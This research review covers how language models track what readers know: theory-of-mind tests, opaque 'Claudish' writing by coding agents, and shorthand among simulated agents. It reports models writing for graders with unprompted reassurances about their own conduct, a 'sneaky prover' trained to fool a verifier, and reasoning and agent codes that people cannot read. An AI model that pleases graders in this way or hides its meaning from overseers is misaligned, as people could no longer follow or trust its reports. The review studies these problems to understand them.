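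De Haan and colleagues also reproduce another group's results for a reworded set of older false-belief questions. OpenAI's o3-mini has a setting for how much it reasons, and its scores show why a test needs both versions of a story:

| Amount of reasoning | Character is wrong | Character knows the truth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
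| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, the model became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, and its average stayed the same. It seems to have become more likely to assume that the character was mistaken. A speaker with that tendency would keep telling listeners things they already knew. With more reasoning, OpenAI's o1 improved from 37% to 49% on true beliefs, with almost no loss on false ones.

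### Learning to predict a partner's thoughts

All these tests are about characters in stories, whereas *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to represent a partner it is working with. During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B do a task together, and the partner writes out its private reasoning. The researchers train the other agent, which sees only its own side of the task, to produce ten vectors that match ten of the partner's internal states, spread across that reasoning. Afterwards, the agent produces ten such vectors before each decision, without access to the partner's reasoning, and uses them to reason and act.

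This improved coordination. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, the average score rose from 94.7 to 106.7. Agents trained to describe the partner's reasoning in words reached only 97.6. An agent told what the partner intended to do next scored 117.7, so the vectors produced about half the improvement that this information did. They also helped with partners the agent hadn't trained with, including the much stronger GPT-5.4.

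The researchers also tested belief reasoning before and after training, using 300 questions of each type about moments in the game. Each question had six possible answers.

| Question about the partner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What does it believe you are trying to do? | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| What is it trying to do? | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| What will it do next? | 55.3% | 64.0% |

Training raised accuracy from 74% to 88% on a false-belief test with ingredients hidden in cupboards. But the untrained model also reached 88% when it answered each question three times and the majority answer was used, so the gain again looks more like improved reliability than a new ability.

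The experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning with only a shared reward would teach, because the training never rewarded the agents for doing well at the task. It taught them directly from the partner's thoughts, so their better answers about those thoughts are not surprising. Saad and colleagues describe an intermediate approach by Oguntola and colleagues, which rewards agents during multi-agent training for predicting what others believe, and report that it improved collaboration.

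*TOM2VEC* also provides little evidence about speaking. The agents in Overcooked don't send messages. In Decrypto, a game about secret clues, the researchers tested the trained model only in the roles that interpret clues. Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, is a closer test of speaking. The average score rose from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25, but it doesn't show whether the players gave better hints or understood them better. Agents also talk in a negotiation game, where the share of successful deals rose from 62% to 71%, but the increase was not statistically significant in Sivakumaran and colleagues' own test (p = 0.078).

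### Answering questions and choosing words

A model may correctly answer "yes" when asked whether B knows which server has failed, then write to B, "Server 3 has failed," which B already knows. The question prompted the model to consider B's knowledge. When the model writes a message, it has to consider that knowledge unprompted and adjust what it says accordingly.

Most tests leave out that second step, and so did the studies that found representations of beliefs inside models. Of the 17 earlier theory-of-mind tests, or groups of tests, that Saad and colleagues compare, 13 consist only of questions. Zhong and colleagues list the same limitation for their own study. Understanding a partner also may not help a team much. Saad and colleagues cite a study of people and agents working in a shared space in which theory of mind improved understanding but not the team's performance.

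Saad and colleagues built a test in which the model has to act, by helping a simulated person collect a gem from behind locked doors. Some of the person's instructions are incomplete or ambiguous. For example, the person walks up to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem is also behind a yellow door, so a helpful agent brings both keys. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 human participants, but the models had an advantage because they were given seven worked examples and the people only two. The test also measures how well a model understands an unclear speaker, which is a listening skill.

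Games in which players try to persuade each other come closer to testing speech, but shortcuts work there too. Mittal (2026) points out in *Triadic Werewolf* that villagers in a two-sided game can do well just by voting out whoever seems most suspicious. Mittal added a Jester, who wins only by being voted out and therefore tries to look suspicious. When GPT-4.1, an older model, played every role, the villagers won all 11 games without the Jester and 35% of games with it.

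Some of that drop may have nothing to do with theory of mind, because a third side gives the villagers another way to lose even if they play well. The werewolves' behaviour is stronger evidence, because they know who the other werewolf is and can infer that any other player who looks unusually suspicious is a villager or the Jester. They still helped vote the Jester out on the first day in 60–70% of the main games, which lost them the game. They couldn't be sure who the Jester was, but they seem to have given too little weight to what the suspicious player might want.

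Mittal didn't train the models, but the same problem could affect training. Sarkar and colleagues' version of Among Us has only two sides, and their listening reward taught crewmates to predict who the imposter was, not what the other players believed. A crewmate could earn that reward by learning which behaviour looks suspicious. Adding a player who benefits from being suspected would hurt crewmates who relied on this, and agents would have more reason to learn what the others want.

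## Whether skill gained with AI partners carries over to human readers

In most of these experiments the partner was another model. Training with such a partner helps a speaker communicate with people only if people need the same things from a message. The few tests with people have had mixed results. Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker became clearer to people after training with a fixed model, while Lazaridou and colleagues' captions became harder for people to understand once the speaker and listener learned together.

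Both experiments used short descriptions of pictures. Coding agents write longer messages, often about hours of work that the reader hasn't watched, and in 2026 many users complained that they couldn't follow these messages.

### The English of coding agents

Users nicknamed the style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models, though some report similar writing from OpenAI's. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as compact technical vocabulary in very short statements about fairly complicated relationships. His examples include "gated on", meaning that one thing can't go ahead until another has happened, and "load-bearing", meaning that something else depends on it. Engineers already used both terms. Deng thinks Claude's style is distinctive in how often it uses such terms, how it combines them and how much it compresses.

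Users have posted many examples online, including these:

| What the agent wrote | In plain English |
|---|---|
| "The prompt will lag the disk" | The prompt may be out of date, so trust the saved file instead |
| "deception-affordance example" | Probably a test case in which part of a program gets a chance to return false answers |
| "All 8 steps run" | All eight steps now work (an earlier version of this note said that only the first one did) |

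A patient reader can work out the metaphor about the disk. The "deception-affordance example" is harder because the agent seems to have coined the term while working. The user had to ask what it meant, and the translation above is another reader's guess. "All 8 steps run" contains no unusual words, but it appeared in a code description, where a new reader would have no reason to suspect that any step didn't run. The agent had corrected the old description instead of writing one for somebody who had never seen it.

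Deng has built a translator for Claudish. A tool like that can explain "gated on", but it can't help much with the third example, where the writer is wrong about what the reader has seen. That mistake is closer to a failure of the listener model than a fondness for jargon is.

Deng also points out that people who spend a lot of time with coding agents come to understand their style immediately. He has caught himself calling things "byte-identical", meaning exactly the same. This familiarity makes it harder to test whether a skill carries over to people, since an experienced user may understand an agent's report only because they have learned its style. Lazaridou and colleagues had a similar worry, so they mixed messages from several speakers to keep their human listeners from getting used to one. A fair test of coding agents would use readers who have rarely worked with one, or at least report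 those readers' results separately.

### Where the style might come from

One explanation is that coding agents learned to write for the readers they had in training. An agent may hand part of a task to a subagent, another model that it directs. A grader, often also a model, may score the result. When a session becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the agent writes itself a summary to continue from. These readers may cope with dense text better than most people, and some of them have already seen the agent's work.

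If this is right, it complicates both sides' positions in the debate about partner training. The agents would have learned from their partners, as its supporters expect, but from the wrong partners. The obvious remedy would be to use the same training method with different readers.

A rival explanation is that the reward was misspecified, so training rewarded something that only resembles good work. For example, graders might prefer text that sounds precise, and the model might then learn to sound precise whether or not anyone could follow it. Good writing is hard to define and harder to measure, so a developer could easily reward a poor substitute without noticing.

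The shorthand might also be useful to the model itself. Suppose an agent keeps referring to something that takes 12 words to describe, and coins a two-word name for it. If the agent gives the description once and uses the name every time, $n$ mentions cost $12 + 2n$ words instead of $12n$. The name saves words from the second mention onwards:

| Mentions | Full description each time | Description once, then the name |
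|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 words | 14 words |
| 2 | 24 words | 16 words |
| 50 | 600 words | 112 words |

An agent might coin a name for something and use it 50 times in its notes but only once in its final report. The name makes the notes much shorter. In the report, explaining the name wastes words, while leaving it unexplained saves ten words but confuses the reader. So a habit that helps the model reason could do harm by carrying over into messages for other people.

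Users report that the style gets worse in long sessions, which fits this explanation. But some also find it in an agent's first reply to a new request, when it has no notes to shorten. That looks more like a habit from training, though the training may have rewarded compression.

All of this is conjecture, because people outside the companies are inferring a cause from finished text, and several causes could be contributing. An experiment could separate some of them by training copies of one model on the same tasks, some with subagents to write to and some without, and then giving the copies' reports to people who know nothing about the work.

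### Reasoning that turned into shorthand

Some evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic used older Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training, and researchers read many of the summaries. In a few kinds of reinforcement learning task, the model's reasoning became illegible when it went on for a long time, filling with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis.

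The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model began the puzzle in ordinary language, but in most episodes with long reasoning the language gradually became incomprehensible. In the published extract, hyphens join words, cards and arrows. The extract also contains 17 skull emojis, the German word "verdammt" ("damn") and a remark that the jack of diamonds is "THE NEW CANCER". Much of it seems to track which cards occupy the puzzle's few free spaces.

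A model can solve a card puzzle without informing anyone, so this shorthand probably didn't develop for a subagent. As in Sullivan and Koller's experiments, the writer and the reader were the same network. The result supports the idea that models compress for their own use, at least in their reasoning. It doesn't show that the jargon in messages to users has the same origin.

Anthropic also reports that the model typically went back to a more normal register shortly before it called a tool or replied to a person. The model could still write ordinary English, and the timing of the switch is some evidence that it was sensitive to its audience.

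But it made the same switch before tool calls. A tool call is a command to a program, which has no beliefs to take into account and fails if the command is malformed. A simple rule, "write normally when the reasoning ends", would produce both switches without any model of the reader.

A normal register also doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand. Suppose agent A has spent an hour reasoning about the failed server in symbols and skulls, and then reports, "The backup-blocked node is gated on snapshot completion." The sentence is grammatical and contains no skulls, but B still doesn't know which server to leave alone. A has adapted its style to a human reader but hasn't accounted for what this reader knows. Complaints from the model's first users, inside and outside Anthropic, fit this pattern. They said its writing was dense and hard to follow in places, and that it volunteered less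 explanation of what it was doing. Anthropic cautions that not all of these users' feedback matched its measurements.

A better test would have the model report the same work to two readers, a colleague who had followed the whole session and a newcomer. If only the newcomer's report explains the names the model coined, the model is adjusting to what the reader knows. If both reports are in tidy English but neither explains the names, it has only learned which register to use.

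### Writing for a grader

The same system card describes an experiment on a different kind of audience, the grader. During training, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes seemed to consider how its work would be graded, almost always without saying so. The researchers detected this mainly with a tool that translates the model's internal activations into short descriptions. These descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers checked them against simpler probes.

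They then tested whether this awareness affected the model's writing. They compared the model's activations on "The Assistant is writing code:" with its activations on versions that added that the assistant would be graded or was exploiting a model that judged it. The difference gave them a direction that roughly represents "somebody is grading this", and they pushed the model's activations away from it during coding tasks.

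In the text it wrote for users, the model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the instructions. Its reward for behaviour on these tasks also fell, which suggests that graders had been encouraging these habits. The content of its solutions changed much less than their presentation.

So the model represents something about who will judge its text, and this affects how it writes. The result also directly supports the idea that training can reward a manner of presentation, but the habits it found are forms of reassurance, and the experiment did not measure jargon. Representing that a grader exists is also much less than representing what the grader has read, since a model could add "as you requested" for any grader.

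The findings also call for caution because the researchers ran these analyses on a version of the model that they say differs in important ways from the one they released. In addition, when they rewrote training tasks to look more like real use, the three habits became less common but the awareness of grading fell only modestly, so something else about the tasks must also have encouraged the habits.

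The card contains one more hint about causes. Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Its review lists harder-to-read reasoning among the ways the new model had got worse. According to the review, staff had expected some of these changes, which it doesn't identify, as a likely result of decisions made to improve other aspects of the model. Staff may therefore have accepted less legible reasoning in exchange for other improvements, but the review doesn't establish that they did.

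### Jargon without any training

Agents can also develop jargon while they are in use. In September 2026 Emergence, a laboratory in New York, reported on eight simulated worlds, each starting with ten agents. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet that studied the full report, seven of the worlds each used models from a single developer, and the eighth mixed models from different developers. The agents managed resources, built tools, talked and voted, and most of the worlds ran for 16 days.

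New expressions started with individual agents and spread to the others. In the Claude world, an agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so this probably meant that each of three checks had made the paper more accurate. DeepSeek agents called a program that made tools for the others a "forge-smith". Agents in the Mistral world used the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times, as a reminder that the shared record kept everyone's past actions and affected how others judged them.

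Emergence classed 40% of messages as opaque in the Gemini world, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world. The judges were other language models, instructed to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning. The percentages are therefore predictions about human readers, not measurements of how many messages people failed to understand.

Even modest errors by the judges would change the comparison. Suppose they recognise 80% of the messages that really are opaque, but also mark 20% of the clear ones as opaque. If $q$ is the true share, the reported share is

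$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.$$

A reported 40% then corresponds to a true share of 33%, and a reported 30% to 17%. The Gemini agents would have been twice as likely as the Claude agents to write something opaque, rather than a third more likely, as reported. Judges who understood jargon better than people do would instead make all the worlds look clearer than they were.

Accounts of the study also conflict. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post, attributes the judgements to human reviewers, but The Insider's description is more specific and comes from the study's report. The post also gives higher figures for the first days: about 55% for Gemini, 50% for OpenAI, over 40% for Claude and 20% for DeepSeek. It says the Qwen and Mistral agents stayed broadly legible. If the two sets of percentages measured the same thing, the messages would have become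 clearer after the first days, but *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, from the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, reports that people understood the conversations less and less over time.

Andrea Baronchelli, a physicist who has studied how groups settle on shared words for about twenty years, notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that the study is a preprint and that Emergence ran each world only once. The study shows that such expressions can arise, but not how reliably they do, and one run per world is not enough to show that Gemini agents generally use more jargon than Claude agents.

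Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so, and no training took place in these worlds. The study is therefore evidence about conventions that form through use, which agents can pick up from earlier messages without any change to the underlying model. Baronchelli finds this unsurprising for agents that interact repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and need to coordinate. People also formed conventions this way in an experiment he published with Damon Centola in 2015. Pairs of people named the same face and earned a reward if they chose the same name, and they could see only their partner's choice. In groups where everyone could meet everyone else, one name spread until the whole group used it, while in more restricted networks local names could persist.

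This limits what any change in training can achieve. A model that had learned to write perfectly clear reports could still pick up the term "cold hands" after two weeks among other agents. To write clearly for a new reader, it would have to notice that the reader wasn't there when the term got its meaning.

Efficiency probably isn't the whole explanation for these terms. The linguist Niall Curry, quoted by ČT24, suggests that agents may be trying to communicate more efficiently and reduce computing costs. But the sentence about the cold hands has 13 words, while "Three independent checks each made the paper more accurate" has nine. Another linguist, Tony Thorne, compares the agents' language to slang and professional jargon, which can strengthen a group's sense of belonging and exclude outsiders. Models may or may not have anything like a sense of belonging, but they were trained on a great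 deal of text by people who do.

Agents under stronger pressure to be brief can abandon English. *GlossoGen* (2026) gave each agent in an emergency-response task different information and a limited message budget. With the right conditions, including a chance to review what had happened after each attempt, sufficiently capable models developed new codes. New agents could learn these codes, and so, in some cases, could models too weak to have invented one. A code can therefore pass a test with new AI partners even if no person could read it without studying it first.

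### Worlds with several kinds of model

If different models have different habits, mixing them might keep their language closer to ordinary English, for much the same reason that varied partners make private codes less useful. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, reports that the Emergence agents used less slang and jargon when agents built on different models took part. This claim is a single clause in a short commentary on a university news article, has no figures to support it, and needs to be checked against the study's data.

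The mixed world also had jargon. SmarterArticles counts 1,472 uses there of "cold read", meaning a check by somebody with no stake in the result. This is compatible with less jargon overall, but it shows that a term can spread among models from different developers.

A lower share of opaque messages in the mixed world than in the Gemini world wouldn't be enough to show that mixing helped. If Qwen and Mistral agents wrote 10% of their messages opaquely and the other agents matched the blog post's percentages for the first days, a world with equal numbers of agents from the six developers would average about 31% opaque messages even if mixing had no effect. That is well below the 55% in the Gemini world. To show a benefit, the mixed world would have to fall below this average in several runs.

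### Whether a model can stand in for a person

The judges in Emergence stood in for people, as did the simulated users in CollabLLM and the fixed listener in Vaduguru and colleagues' work. Training with people takes too long for most purposes, so it matters a great deal whether a model can take their place.

One objection is that having a strong model explain things to a weak one won't teach it to write clearly for people. A weak model and a person new to the task may both misunderstand a report, but for different reasons. The weak model may know every technical term but lose track of a long argument, while the person may follow the argument easily once somebody explains the terms.

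The formula for the best speaker makes this objection more precise. Let $A(u)$ be the chance that the AI reader understands message $u$, let $H(u)$ be the chance that a person does, and let $\lambda = 1/\beta$ measure how hard training pushes towards the AI reader's success. If the speaker is rewarded for that success, then

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[H(u)] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(A(u), H(u)\big).$$

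A little more training with an AI reader helps human readers if the messages the AI understands better than average also tend to be the ones people understand better than average. The AI reader has to benefit from the same changes in wording as people do, but it doesn't have to be as capable as a person.

Here is a case where it doesn't. A speaker chooses among three reports, and before training each is equally likely:

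| Report | Small model understands | Newcomer understands |
|---|---|---|
| Technical terms, every step spelled out | 90% | 40% |
| Plain words, one step left out | 50% | 80% |
| Plain words, every step spelled out | 90% | 90% |

Training the speaker strongly for the small model's success eliminates the second report and leaves the other two equally likely. The share of reports the small model understands rises from 77% to 90%, while the newcomer's share falls from 70% to 65%. The speaker could always have chosen the report the newcomer understands best, but training didn't favor it over the first report because the small model understands both equally well.

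The objection is stronger for some kinds of jargon than for others. For coined names like "the backup-blocked node", a model that hasn't seen the transcript could be a reasonable stand-in for a human reader, because neither would know what the name refers to. It is a worse stand-in for established technical terms. One of the DeepSeek agents in the Emergence study used "demurrage", which means a charge on holding an asset. That word probably appears many times in a language model's training data, but most people have rarely seen it. Deng remarks that Claude can draw on the precise terminology of many communities in a way that no individual necessarily could. A model reader has the same advantage, so it would not flag such terms as unclear.

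Telling a model to act like someone who doesn't know the terms might help. But there is evidence that chat models are worse than pretrained ones at predicting people's answers, so it makes sense to check the result with real people.

Some experimental evidence suggests the opposite. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover earned a reward in its helpful role when the verifier accepted a correct solution, and in its sneaky role when the verifier accepted a wrong one. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier learned from the wrong solutions that had fooled it.

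People then checked solutions under time pressure. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as the prover's training went on, although the reward for making them easy to check came only from a small model. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder to check.

People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Tricks that fooled the small model fooled people too. The two must therefore have shared some weaknesses as well as some needs. This counts against a strong version of the objection, at least for school mathematics.

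The experiment doesn't settle whether coding agents' skill carries over to human readers. The people and the verifier saw the same problem, and almost everybody knows the vocabulary of school mathematics, so neither kind of reader lacked context that the other had. The main difficulty was following the steps, and spelling them out helped both. The experiment didn't test a case like the first report in the table above, where the small model knows the terms and the person doesn't.

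Checking a solution is also a different task from acting on a message. Readers can confirm that each line of a calculation follows from the last without understanding why it was done that way. They can also act on a report that server 3 needs a restart when they have no way to check it.

Before training anything, developers could test with little effort whether a model can stand in for human readers of coding reports. They could collect a few hundred reports from existing agents, ask both a fresh model and people new to each task to act on them, and see whether the two succeed on the same reports. Comparing reports about the same piece of work would matter most, since a model and a person might agree that some tasks are harder to explain but disagree about which explanation is better. If technical terms account for most of the cases where the model succeeds and people fail, the developers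 would know which readers to add.
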